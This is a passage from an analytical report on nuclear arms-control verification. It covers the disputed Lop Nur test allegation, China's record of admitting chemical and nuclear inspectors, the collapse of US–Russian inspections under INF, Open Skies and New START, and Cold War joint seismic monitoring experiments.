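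China has consistently denied the charge. Its foreign ministry called it "completely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he accused China. The timing makes Beijing's claim about an excuse somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't show what happened at Lop Nur.

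Yeaw also said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its test site in Nevada. If this is true, China has helped create the uncertainty it now suffers from, because closer stations would make it easier to explain a tremor that was not caused by a nuclear test. Khrushchev was willing to accept a few such instruments in the 1960s.

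### Why inspectors cannot settle it

The treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve ambiguous signals like this one, but the Council cannot order any until the treaty enters into force. By failing to ratify, the United States and China have both helped to block an inspection that might support the US accusation or clear China. Even if both ratified now, the other countries on the list, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, could still prevent the treaty from taking effect.

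An inspection now would also be much less useful than one in June 2020. The aftershocks and short-lived gases are gone. A cavity, rubble and some radioactive material might remain deep underground, but NORSAR could not determine the exact location, and drilling would require another vote. It is also unclear whether Washington could have won 30 votes in 2020, when its evidence was a weak seismic signal and intelligence it might not have wanted to share.

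China could still invite visitors voluntarily. On May 1, 2026, France, Britain and the United States proposed that the five recognized nuclear powers discuss how to better detect tests of any size, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). In 2005, the association had recommended voluntary measures at the test sites, but some governments called the idea premature at the time.

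American and Chinese officials also discussed the allegations privately during 2026. They met alongside other gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The Americans proposed radiation and seismic sensors. In October, an unnamed source told CNN, whose report appeared as Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, that China had first raised the idea of visits to each other's nuclear laboratories and that the United States was also willing to discuss visits to test sites. Three days later, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that China had made no such proposal.

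Both versions come from unnamed officials, and both could be partly true if someone mentioned visits informally without making an offer. Some former American officials suspected that China only wanted to create a good atmosphere before a summit. Washington's message was also mixed. On October 8 the US delegation at the United Nations held a public event where Yeaw repeated the charge against China and argued that the existing system could not verify a ban on all nuclear explosions. Diplomats called his presentation "confrontational".

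The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that on November 19 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing those risks.

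## Where else has China admitted or refused inspectors?

China's chemical industry is the best evidence that the country doesn't object to foreign inspectors in general, despite its resistance to test-ban inspections. In its November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office counted 701 chemical weapons inspections in China by the end of 2024, which it described as more than in any other country. China has opened much less of its nuclear industry to inspectors, and none of its nuclear arsenal.

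### Chemical plants and Japanese weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare plants that make or use certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects some of them. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023), China had declared 1,450 plant sites for the previous year. Of these, 1,390 were above the threshold for inspection, about 28 percent of the world total. By April 2023, China had received 475 inspections of industrial plants and other lawful chemical work.

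The white paper reports 508 inspections of civilian industrial sites by the end of 2024. If this count and the earlier one cover roughly the same kinds of visit, inspectors made 33 visits in about 20 months, or about 20 a year. At that rate they would need 70 years to visit every site once. They give much more attention to the more dangerous chemicals, though. In 2022, when the pandemic still limited travel, 14 of the 15 inspections were of plants handling chemicals on the second of the convention's three lists. A company making ordinary industrial chemicals could therefore go decades without an inspection.

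These visits are probably more relevant to data centers than anything in China's nuclear record, because chemical plants have commercial owners, trade secrets and possible military uses. In 2023 Beijing asked other members to make inspections more efficient without adding to the work of industry, and to distribute them more evenly between countries. The request is reasonable for the country with the most sites, but granting it would also mean fewer checks on China.

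China has also admitted inspectors to a military institute, though only at a declared facility where it could expect them. In June 2019 the OPCW made a technical visit to a facility belonging to the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of the Academy of Military Sciences. The convention allows members to make small amounts of the most dangerous agents at such facilities, for purposes such as testing protective equipment. China received another inspection in this category in 2022.

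A further 146 inspections by April 2023, nearly a quarter of the total, concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China in 1945. Searchers have found them in more than 120 places. OPCW (2017) reported an estimated 330,000 still buried at one site, Haerbaling in Jilin province. The convention requires Japan to pay for destroying the weapons, and OPCW inspectors check the work. By March 2023 the operation had destroyed 65,903, and Japan had missed four deadlines for finishing.

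China has gone beyond what these inspections require. Since 2013, it has joined Japan in inviting the OPCW's director-general and members of its Executive Council to see the destruction plants. Another such visit, to Haerbaling and Mudanjiang, took place in September 2024 (OPCW, 2024). But China has good reason to welcome the visitors, who put pressure on Japan and learn about old Japanese shells, not Chinese forces. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this access has almost no security cost.

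The 475 and 146 inspections add up to all 621 that China had received by April 2023, so none was a challenge inspection. China's record therefore covers visits to declared sites and is little evidence of how it would respond if a foreign government suspected it of having an undeclared one.

China has also opposed giving the OPCW the power to assign blame. In June 2018, members of the convention voted to have the organization identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. China and 23 other states voted against, and for five years China voted against the OPCW's budget because it included money for this work. It argued that the convention did not provide for such investigations and that they were not impartial. China had been similarly wary in the test-ban talks of letting other states' suspicions trigger inspections.

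On biological weapons, China now asks for more verification than the United States does. China's State Council Information Office calls for a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with "an effective verification mechanism", the kind of agreement Washington rejected in 2001. This is weaker evidence of willingness to accept inspectors than the chemical inspections are, because China has not had to admit anyone under such a protocol and may expect other governments to block it.

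### Nuclear plants by invitation

China was late to accept IAEA safeguards. In 1985 it was the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers with no civilian plants under them, and it surprised delegates at the agency's annual conference by offering to open some, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The resulting agreement took effect in September 1989 (*Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine*, 1989). The IAEA added China's Additional Protocol to its published version of the agreement (*Agreement of 20 September 1988 Between the People's Republic of China*) in April 2002, almost seven years before the American protocol took effect.

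Like the American arrangement, this is a voluntary offer, meaning that China chooses which plants to make available. According to Law.asia's *Voluntary offer, formulation of terms under IAEA safeguards*, a plant gets onto the list when a foreign equipment supplier asks for a safeguards commitment and both the Chinese user and the government agency for defense industry agree. Because China already has nuclear weapons, suppliers seldom ask unless the equipment is especially sensitive. A plant built entirely with Chinese technology has no foreign supplier to make the request.

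Few plants are under inspection. In 2024 the IAEA drew its conclusions from ten selected facilities across all five nuclear powers, according to a summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. The IAEA has counted 58 operating civil reactors in China and almost 30 under construction. Even if all ten facilities had been Chinese power reactors, they would have been only about a sixth of those in operation.

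These visits also support only limited conclusions. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the agency's finding that nuclear material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". A nuclear power can therefore take material out of safeguards. The finding does not cover other civilian plants or any military ones. The United States has much the same exemptions, so these gaps are poor evidence that China is especially averse to inspectors.

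### Plutonium and the cutoff treaty

China's failure to report its civilian plutonium is harder to explain. In December 1997 it was one of nine countries that sent the IAEA notes on managing plutonium, reproduced in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies*. Participants also report how much separated civilian plutonium they hold. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), China's last report gave 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016. By March 2, 2026, China had submitted none of the eight reports due since then. The United States also failed to submit a report for 2023, but included some of the missing data a year later.

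No inspectors checked these declarations, and the amount was tiny. Russia reported 66.1 tonnes of civilian plutonium for 2024, more than 1,600 times as much. The missing reports matter because China has since been building a fast-breeder reactor on Changbiao Island, a type that can produce more plutonium than it consumes. The Japan Times (2023) reported that US intelligence officials forecast that the reactor would produce weapons-grade plutonium and could help China quadruple its warheads within 12 years. The newspaper also quoted Pavel Podvig, who thought the program might be entirely civilian but said that the end of the reports made him nervous.

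Hiroshima for Peace, in an assessment covering 2023, considered that China was not producing material for weapons, although its breeder reactors and reprocessing plants could be diverted to this purpose. China's silence about its civilian plutonium does not prove diversion. A more plausible concern is that other governments would use a national total to estimate how many more warheads China could build. The danger of helping an attacker is a weak excuse, because the total would not reveal any targets.

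A verified fissile material cutoff treaty would probably require inspectors at the same breeder and reprocessing plants. China's State Council Information Office supports an "internationally verifiable" treaty, whereas the Bush administration proposed one without inspections in 2004. But China requires that the treaty be negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, after its members agree on a "comprehensive and balanced program of work", and that all the key countries take part. Each condition gives China or another country a reason to postpone the talks. The white paper's passage on the treaty doesn't specify which plants inspectors could enter or whether existing stocks would count. China has therefore accepted verification of a cutoff in principle, but has not yet had to admit inspectors under such a treaty.

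### Why a smaller nuclear power values secrecy

China has refused both limits on its nuclear arsenal and the kind of data exchange that New START required. In the white paper, it argues that each country should decide for itself how much to disclose, and that transparency about "intentions and policies" matters most in practice. Its main example is its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. It also lists twelve white papers since 1995, six reports under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an agreement with Russia on notifying each other of missile launches. In September 2024 it warned several countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific.

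The case for keeping numbers and locations secret is stronger for a small force than for a large one. Suppose an attacker can destroy 95 percent of the missiles it has located, and its missile defenses can then stop ten of the missiles fired in retaliation.

| Missiles in the force | Located by the attacker | Survive the attack | Get past the defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 24 | 14 |
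| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 240 | 230 |

Even if the larger force is completely exposed, it can retaliate with about 40 missiles, which would be a catastrophe for the attacker, while the smaller force can barely retaliate. Exchanging locations on equal terms would therefore be much more dangerous for the country with the smaller force, and better missile defenses would make this worse. China complains at length about American missile defense in its white paper.

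Even a total without any locations could help an attacker. Suppose it has found 80 Chinese missiles but does not know how many there are. If China declared a total of 80 and inspectors confirmed it, the attacker would learn that it had found them all. If the confirmed total was 100, it would know that it had missed 20. Confirmation makes the number more useful to an enemy, which is a problem for a state that depends on uncertainty.

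In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025), Rust, a China analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US non-profit, doubts that more openness would necessarily be a good sign. He argues that giving up secrecy could mean moving away from a defensive posture. He does not explain how, but a force that can't hide may have to be larger or ready to launch sooner.

Rust also summarizes a 2025 article in *International Security* by Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. China used to regard many measures to reduce nuclear risks as counterproductive because they might make its ability to retaliate less secure. Wu suggested that China might be becoming confident enough in its arsenal to discuss such measures. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, and the Soviet Union's acceptance of inspectors after it reached rough parity with the United States.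 It also means that the build-up Washington wants to stop may be making China more willing to talk.

Putting intentions before numbers has some logic too. A count of warheads doesn't show what they are for, and numbers from a country that might use its weapons first do little to reassure China. But inspectors cannot verify an intention, and a government can abandon a no-first-use pledge in a day, while a large arsenal takes years to build. Beijing evidently sees the value of verification for other countries, since it calls in the white paper for those with the largest arsenals to make cuts in a "verifiable, irreversible and legally-binding manner".

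The growth of China's nuclear force has also weakened the argument for secrecy. SIPRI estimates that China has at least 600 warheads and has added about 100 a year since 2023, according to *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, an AFP report (Tandon, 2026). China is right that it is far behind Russia and the United States, which still have more than 80 percent of the world's warheads. But a force of 600 is considerably harder to wipe out than the one that first gave Chinese leaders reason to rely on secrecy.

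### From one meeting to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. The Arms Control Association reports that China chose not to follow up, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan. If that was the real reason, the talks stopped over a political dispute long before anyone had to discuss inspectors. China may also have used the dispute to avoid questions about its nuclear build-up.

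The day before New START expired in February 2026, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called arms control "impossible" without China. Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, replied that China "will not participate in nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage" and that its forces were on a completely different scale from those of the United States and Russia. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, agreed that China should engage but saw no sign that the Trump administration had proposed talks with it (Tandon). China's refusal was public and clear, but the United States may not have made it a concrete offer.

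Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump announced their dialogue on nuclear risks at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. Chinese state media published their joint text as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three of its four points concern United Nations reform, supplies of refined petroleum, and limits on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents repeated a principle Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed in 1985, that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever start one. They also said their dialogue would cover preventing proliferation.

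The declaration sets no limits on weapons, gives no dates and does not provide for monitoring. Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said that the three countries would stay in contact at working level. Xi spoke of seeds that "will surely take root", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026) reported.

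The clause on the International Criminal Court calls state consent a principle of "paramount importance". The clause applies to courts and similar bodies, not to arms inspectors, but it fits China's objection to letting the OPCW assign blame for chemical attacks. All three governments agreed to the clause, so the preference for requiring state consent is no longer distinctively Chinese and may never have been.

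Xi's published remarks repeated that countries should eventually destroy all nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association noticed that they left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China would negotiate. The omission could be a sign of flexibility. It could equally be good manners, since the demand is aimed at his two guests' countries, and China's government had restated it in the white paper only a year earlier.

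Trump gave a further reason for caution when he told Fox News on the morning of the summit that he had asked China to stop building nuclear weapons. He said China answered that it would, but "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" Trump's accounts are not always precise, but if this one is roughly right, China was still demanding American cuts in private. The three presidents promised a dialogue about reducing risks, which Wu thought China might be ready to discuss. That dialogue can begin without anyone declaring or counting warheads.

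## Why did US–Russian inspections end?

When the three presidents met in Shenzhen, American and Russian inspectors had not visited each other's missile bases for more than six years. New START had expired only nine months earlier, so it had been in force for more than five years without inspections. The INF Treaty remained in force without inspections for even longer.

| Agreement | Last US–Russian inspections | End of the agreement |
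|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | May 2001 | August 2019 |
| START I | December 2009 | December 2009 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Flights possible until November 2020 | The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021 |
| New START | March 2020 | February 2026 |

### Eighteen years of the INF Treaty without inspectors

The INF Treaty had no end date, but its inspections were limited to 13 years and ended on schedule at the end of May 2001. American monitors remained at the Votkinsk missile plant under START I. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the Bush administration agreed to end that monitoring as well, and Russia later rejected American efforts to restore it.

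The dispute that ended the INF Treaty began years after the last inspection under it. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said the tests had begun in the late 2000s. He said Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so each set of tests could look legal by itself. Russia admitted that the missile existed but said its range was only 480 kilometers.

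Inspectors did not miss the 9M729, and Russia did not expel them in order to build it. Inspections would probably not have settled the dispute over its range either, because the INF rules allowed visits only to an agreed list of sites, and inspectors could not determine a cruise missile's range by measuring it. In January 2019 Russian officers showed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign military attachés near Moscow. The United States did not attend, arguing that a static display could not prove the range. It was right, but other governments then had to choose between Russia's stated range and American intelligence that was mostly secret. The NATO allies, which had seen some of that intelligence, supported the United States.

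Russia made its own accusations, mainly that American missile defense launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. It had no right to inspect the launchers either. Regular inspections might have let the two sides trade visits, though the range of the Russian missile would still have been in dispute. The United States announced its withdrawal from the INF Treaty in February 2019, and the treaty ended on August 2.

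### Where could Open Skies aircraft fly?

The Open Skies Treaty, which revived an idea Eisenhower proposed in 1955, took effect in 2002. Under it, more than 30 countries in North America and Europe let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory at short notice. Officers from the host country flew on board, every member could obtain copies of the pictures, and the treaty limited their resolution.

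From 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers. It also refused flights close to its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that Moscow recognizes as independent states. The treaty kept aircraft ten kilometers away from the borders of non-members, so this dispute was about whether the two regions belonged to Georgia. In response, the United States limited Russian flights over Hawaii and stopped letting Russian crews stay overnight at two air bases. In September 2019, Russia refused a flight over a large military exercise.

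President Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian violations. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, added that Moscow appeared to be using pictures from the treaty's flights to help it target American and European infrastructure. The withdrawal took effect in November. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of Russia to Washington. It did not get the guarantees it wanted and left in December 2021. Both governments said they feared what the other would do with the pictures, although both also had satellites. The pictures probably mattered more to the smaller members, many of which had no satellites.

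### What inspectors counted under New START

START I expired in December 2009, before its replacement was ready. The U.S. State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011) records that the first American team under New START arrived in Russia on April 13, 2011, so the two countries had gone 16 months without inspections.

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could make up to ten Type One inspections a year at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, and up to eight Type Two inspections at places that held only non-deployed systems, such as spare missiles.

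At the start of a Type One inspection of a missile or submarine base, the host declared how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover, as it could under START I. The new rules were stricter because they counted the actual number of warheads on each missile toward the limit, whereas START I had assigned a standard number to each missile type. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left Votkinsk.

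Checking ten missiles a year could detect even small-scale cheating. Suppose Russia had 400 deployed missiles and secretly put one extra warhead on each of 20. The extra warheads would equal only 1.3 percent of the treaty limit, but inspectors choosing ten missiles at random each year would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20 within a year, and a 79 percent chance within three years. In practice, inspectors could choose only from the missiles at the base they were visiting, and Russia might have tried to hide the ones with extra warheads.

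Each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Both evidently continued to do so, since the Arms Control Association counted 252 inspections by February 2018, exactly 36 a year for seven years. The two countries carried out another 76 in the two years before the pandemic, for a final total of 328. The Association also counted more than 14,700 notifications about the location and movement of weapons by February 2018, and that number eventually passed 25,000.

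### From the pandemic to the refusal

US and Russian government documents show that Russia began refusing inspections before 2023, after more than two years without any visits. Press accounts disagree about when the inspections stopped, and Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* says that Russia stopped allowing them in 2023.

The United States and Russia halted inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that in mid-2021 they began discussing how to resume inspections but could not agree. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) says that the United States was ready to receive Russian inspectors from June 2022. Russia had not announced plans to send a team since February 25, 2020.

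In August 2022 the United States notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection within days. On August 8 Russia exempted all its sites from inspection under a clause allowing temporary exemptions in exceptional cases. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said the US notice triggered Moscow's refusal, according to DW's *New START* (2022).

The Russian Foreign Ministry gave mostly practical reasons for the exemption in *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022). Normal flights between the two countries had stopped, and American allies had closed their airspace to planes carrying Russian inspectors. Countries on possible routes had also tightened visa rules for inspectors and crews. American teams had none of these problems, so the ministry argued that resuming inspections would give the United States an advantage. It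 also cited the pandemic, noting that the United States was recording more than 120,000 new cases a day. It called the exemption temporary and promised to cancel it once the two sides had solved the problems.

*Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) reports Moscow's complaint that Washington had attempted an inspection without prior notice while these issues were unresolved. The treaty's inspections were meant to happen at short notice, but after such a long break it was reasonable to want to settle the arrangements first. The State Department's spokesman replied that American sanctions "don't prevent Russian inspectors from conducting treaty inspections", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. His assurance covered American rules but not those of other countries on the inspectors' route.

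Russia's next actions suggest that the travel problems, though real, were not the main obstacle. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which existed to handle such disputes, was due to meet in Egypt in November, but Russia called the meeting off. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia first described this as a postponement and later refused to set a new date because of American statements and actions over Ukraine. On January 31, 2023, the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance.

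### The suspension of February 2023

A week later the Russian Foreign Ministry gave a much more political explanation in its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023). It said that Washington's aim of inflicting a "strategic defeat" on Russia ruled out business as usual. It called American requests for inspections cynical because Ukraine, with what it described as obvious American help, had tried to attack the sites inspectors would visit. Ukrainian drones had struck the bomber base at Engels two months earlier.

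The ministry also revived an old complaint about weapons that the United States no longer counted. To meet the limits, the United States had disabled some missile tubes on its submarines and converted some B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Russia said it could not properly verify these changes and that they had removed more than 100 launchers and bombers from the count.

President Putin announced on February 21 that Russia was suspending the treaty. Both houses of parliament approved the next day, and the suspension took effect on February 28. The treaty had no provision for suspension, as the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* points out, and Washington called the step legally invalid. The Russian Foreign Ministry instead cited general principles of treaty law, claiming that the United States had committed a material breach and that circumstances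 had fundamentally changed. It also complained about American missile defenses and the nuclear forces of Britain and France.

Some cooperation continued after the suspension. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits until February 2026 and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. It said it could reverse the suspension if Washington made an honest effort at general de-escalation.

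The State Department's fact sheet lists four US countermeasures. The United States withheld its twice-yearly data in March 2023, and on June 1 it stopped sending most notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and began withholding data from missile tests. It called these steps reversible and continued to observe the treaty's limits. In May it also published its warhead and launcher totals. By that summer, the numerical limits were almost the only part of New START that either side still observed.

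In November 2023, Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's 2000 ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He said this put Russia in the same position as the United States. The withdrawal ended no inspections, because the treaty had not entered into force. Russia also kept its monitoring stations running. Like Moscow's complaints about flights and visas, the withdrawal shows how much Russia valued formal equality with the United States.

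### Keeping the limits without inspectors

Both sides seem to have largely stayed within the agreed numerical limits. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the State Department judged in January 2023 that Russia was probably below the warhead limit at the end of 2022 and that any earlier excess was not militarily significant.

The U.S. State Department was slightly less sure two years later. In its 2025 *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, it had high confidence that Russia did not go far beyond the treaty's limits in 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. It called this a serious compliance concern but did not conclude that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security. This assessment is fairly good evidence of Russian restraint, since the department accused Russia of several other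 violations in the same report and had no obvious reason to be lenient.

The uncertainty was about warheads, because satellites cannot count those inside a missile. Without inspections or new declarations, American analysts had no up-to-date baseline. They still had nine years of inspection results, but these became less useful with each year without visits. The department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number of warheads, but considered them "uniquely valuable" for judging Russian compliance.

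### Expiry and the talks that did not follow

On September 22, 2025, Putin proposed that both countries keep to New START's limits for at least a year after the treaty expired. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) says that Washington never sent a formal reply. The treaty had already used its only permitted extension, so it ended on February 5, 2026. The ministry declared that neither side had any further obligations under it.

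The offer would not have brought inspectors back. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, note that it kept the treaty's numerical limits without its definitions or verification. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, thought this would let each side do more or less what it wanted, and he expected American submarines to go to sea with more warheads. Still, Russia had largely kept a similar promise since 2023, so accepting the offer might have had some value, at least for a year.

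Fox News reported that Trump called New START a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated" and said he wanted a modernized treaty. Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, said that extending New START would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. He objected that the treaty covered neither China's forces nor Russia's tactical nuclear weapons. Russia replied that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

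American and Russian negotiators discussed the problem in Abu Dhabi that week, alongside talks on Ukraine. Axios reported that they had considered an informal deal to respect the limits for at least six months. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. He also said both sides saw a need to start talks as soon as possible. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported that the two countries did agree to restore high-level military contacts, which had lapsed in 2021.

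Little followed. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use what he called its "breakaway nuclear capability", presumably the ability to load stored warheads onto existing missiles. His remarks appeared in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In August *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a review of the first six months after the treaty ended in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, still described Washington as unwilling to hold a dialogue under current conditions. On September 28 Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would need long, expert-level work, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

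The Arms Control Association reports that the United States and Russia held three meetings on strategic stability under President Biden before Washington broke off the talks over the invasion of Ukraine. By December 2026 the only new forum was the three-way dialogue announced in Shenzhen, and no side had published a plan for restoring inspections.

### Which explanation fits?

New START had no successor partly because the United States wanted to include China, which refused to take part. That dispute does not explain why inspections ended, because they stopped six years before the treaty expired and the Biden administration asked to resume them without any Chinese involvement.

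American domestic politics also affected the treaties more than the inspections. The United States left the INF and Open Skies treaties in Trump's first term, and Putin's offer went unanswered in his second. Biden extended New START for five years two weeks after taking office, but inspections never resumed during his presidency, and he chose not to rejoin Open Skies. In Russia, parliament approved the suspension within a day of Putin's announcement, which gives little sign of independent pressure from legislators.

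Accusations of cheating ended the INF Treaty, although Trump had also complained that it left China free to build the same missiles. Such accusations explain less well what happened to New START. Russia was already complaining about converted American submarines and bombers in February 2018, but took part in inspections for two more years. The complaint had some basis, as Lewis, who once looked into how the navy had disabled the submarine tubes, thought the method seemed fairly easy to reverse. But Moscow used the issue to justify a break it had not previously considered necessary.

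Neither government has publicly said that New START inspections ended because inspectors stole secrets. The Russian statement of February 2023 describes something close to Coe and Vaynman's security problem, in which access helps an attacker. A government whose bomber bases are under attack has reason to keep out inspectors from a country that is arming the attacker, even if satellites have already shown where the bases are. But Russia had already refused inspections in August 2022, four months before the strikes on Engels, and its statement at the time mentioned no danger to the bases. Fear of attack therefore probably hardened the refusal rather than causing it.

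The war in Ukraine is the explanation that best fits the evidence, though the pandemic stopped the visits first and the two sides had failed to restart them before the invasion. The war led to the flight and visa restrictions that Russia cited in August 2022, the cancellation of the commission's meeting and the attacks on Russian bases. It also made cooperation politically harder, since Moscow would have been receiving American officers as treaty partners while telling its own people that the United States was waging a "hybrid war" against them. Coe and Vaynman's model does not obviously account for this political difficulty, because it would exist even if inspectors learned only whether Russia was complying.

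## Have joint technical experiments changed governments' positions?

New START inspections ended mainly because of the war in Ukraine, not because the inspectors' methods had failed. Some scientists hope that technical work can also influence politics. If researchers from rival countries build and test monitoring tools together, governments might accept inspections they had refused. Since the 1970s, scientists have run such joint experiments with seismic sensors, nuclear explosions and plutonium from weapons. Governments later adopted some of the tools and abandoned others, for reasons that had little to do with how well the tools worked.

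### Two decades of seismology

The Group of Scientific Experts began meeting in Geneva in 1976, under the forum that later became the Conference on Disarmament. Governments from both sides of the Cold War sent seismologists to design a worldwide network for detecting underground nuclear tests. In the group's first trial, in 1984, more than 30 countries exchanged basic measurements of seismic waves, such as their size and time of arrival. Analysts needed more data, so in a 1991 trial the countries also exchanged full recordings, which four data centers processed. The group chose a single center for its last trial, which began in 1995.

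The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network grew out of this work, and the foreword to Johnson's history credits the group with preparing the ground for the negotiations. But the group had no control over whether governments wanted a ban. American, Soviet and British talks on a ban broke down while the group was working, and the Reagan administration did not resume them. The experts' designs became useful when governments took up a ban again in the 1990s.

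### Why Soviet tests looked too large

In the meantime, Washington and Moscow were arguing about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Analysts estimate an explosion's yield, or energy, from the size of its seismic waves:

magnitude = A + B log(yield) + bias correction

A and B come from past explosions of known yield, and the correction allows for the rock beneath each test site. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves much more than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a formula based on Nevada makes Soviet tests look too large. Van Der Vink and Paine cite an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965, which the Nevada formula put at 300 kilotons. In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990 the US government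 repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

American officials also said that seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining n independent kinds of seismic wave, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the factor to 2^(1/√n), or about 1.6 for two kinds and 1.5 for three. Stations inside the Soviet Union could record waves too weak to measure well from abroad and help settle the bias correction. In *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (2018), a history of the monitoring project that followed, the Russian geophysicists Amramina and Pilipenko describe doubts about monitoring as both a cause of distrust and a pretext for delay.

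### Three stations near Semipalatinsk

On May 22, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that they jointly run seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. The Soviet government approved the idea within six days. The first station was working by July 9, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometers from the test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Cochran (1987), who negotiated the project for the council, describes it in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*.

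The American and Soviet seismologists recorded earthquakes, background noise and American nuclear tests. The US government knew the yields of its own tests, so the strength of the waves that reached Kazakhstan could show how much the rock had weakened them. The preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance. They also fitted the assumptions of an American study, which estimated that 40 stations, 25 of them in the Soviet Union, could verify a one-kiloton limit on tests even if a state muffled its tests in large cavities. In September 1987 the teams set off three large chemical explosions to check how sensitive the stations were.

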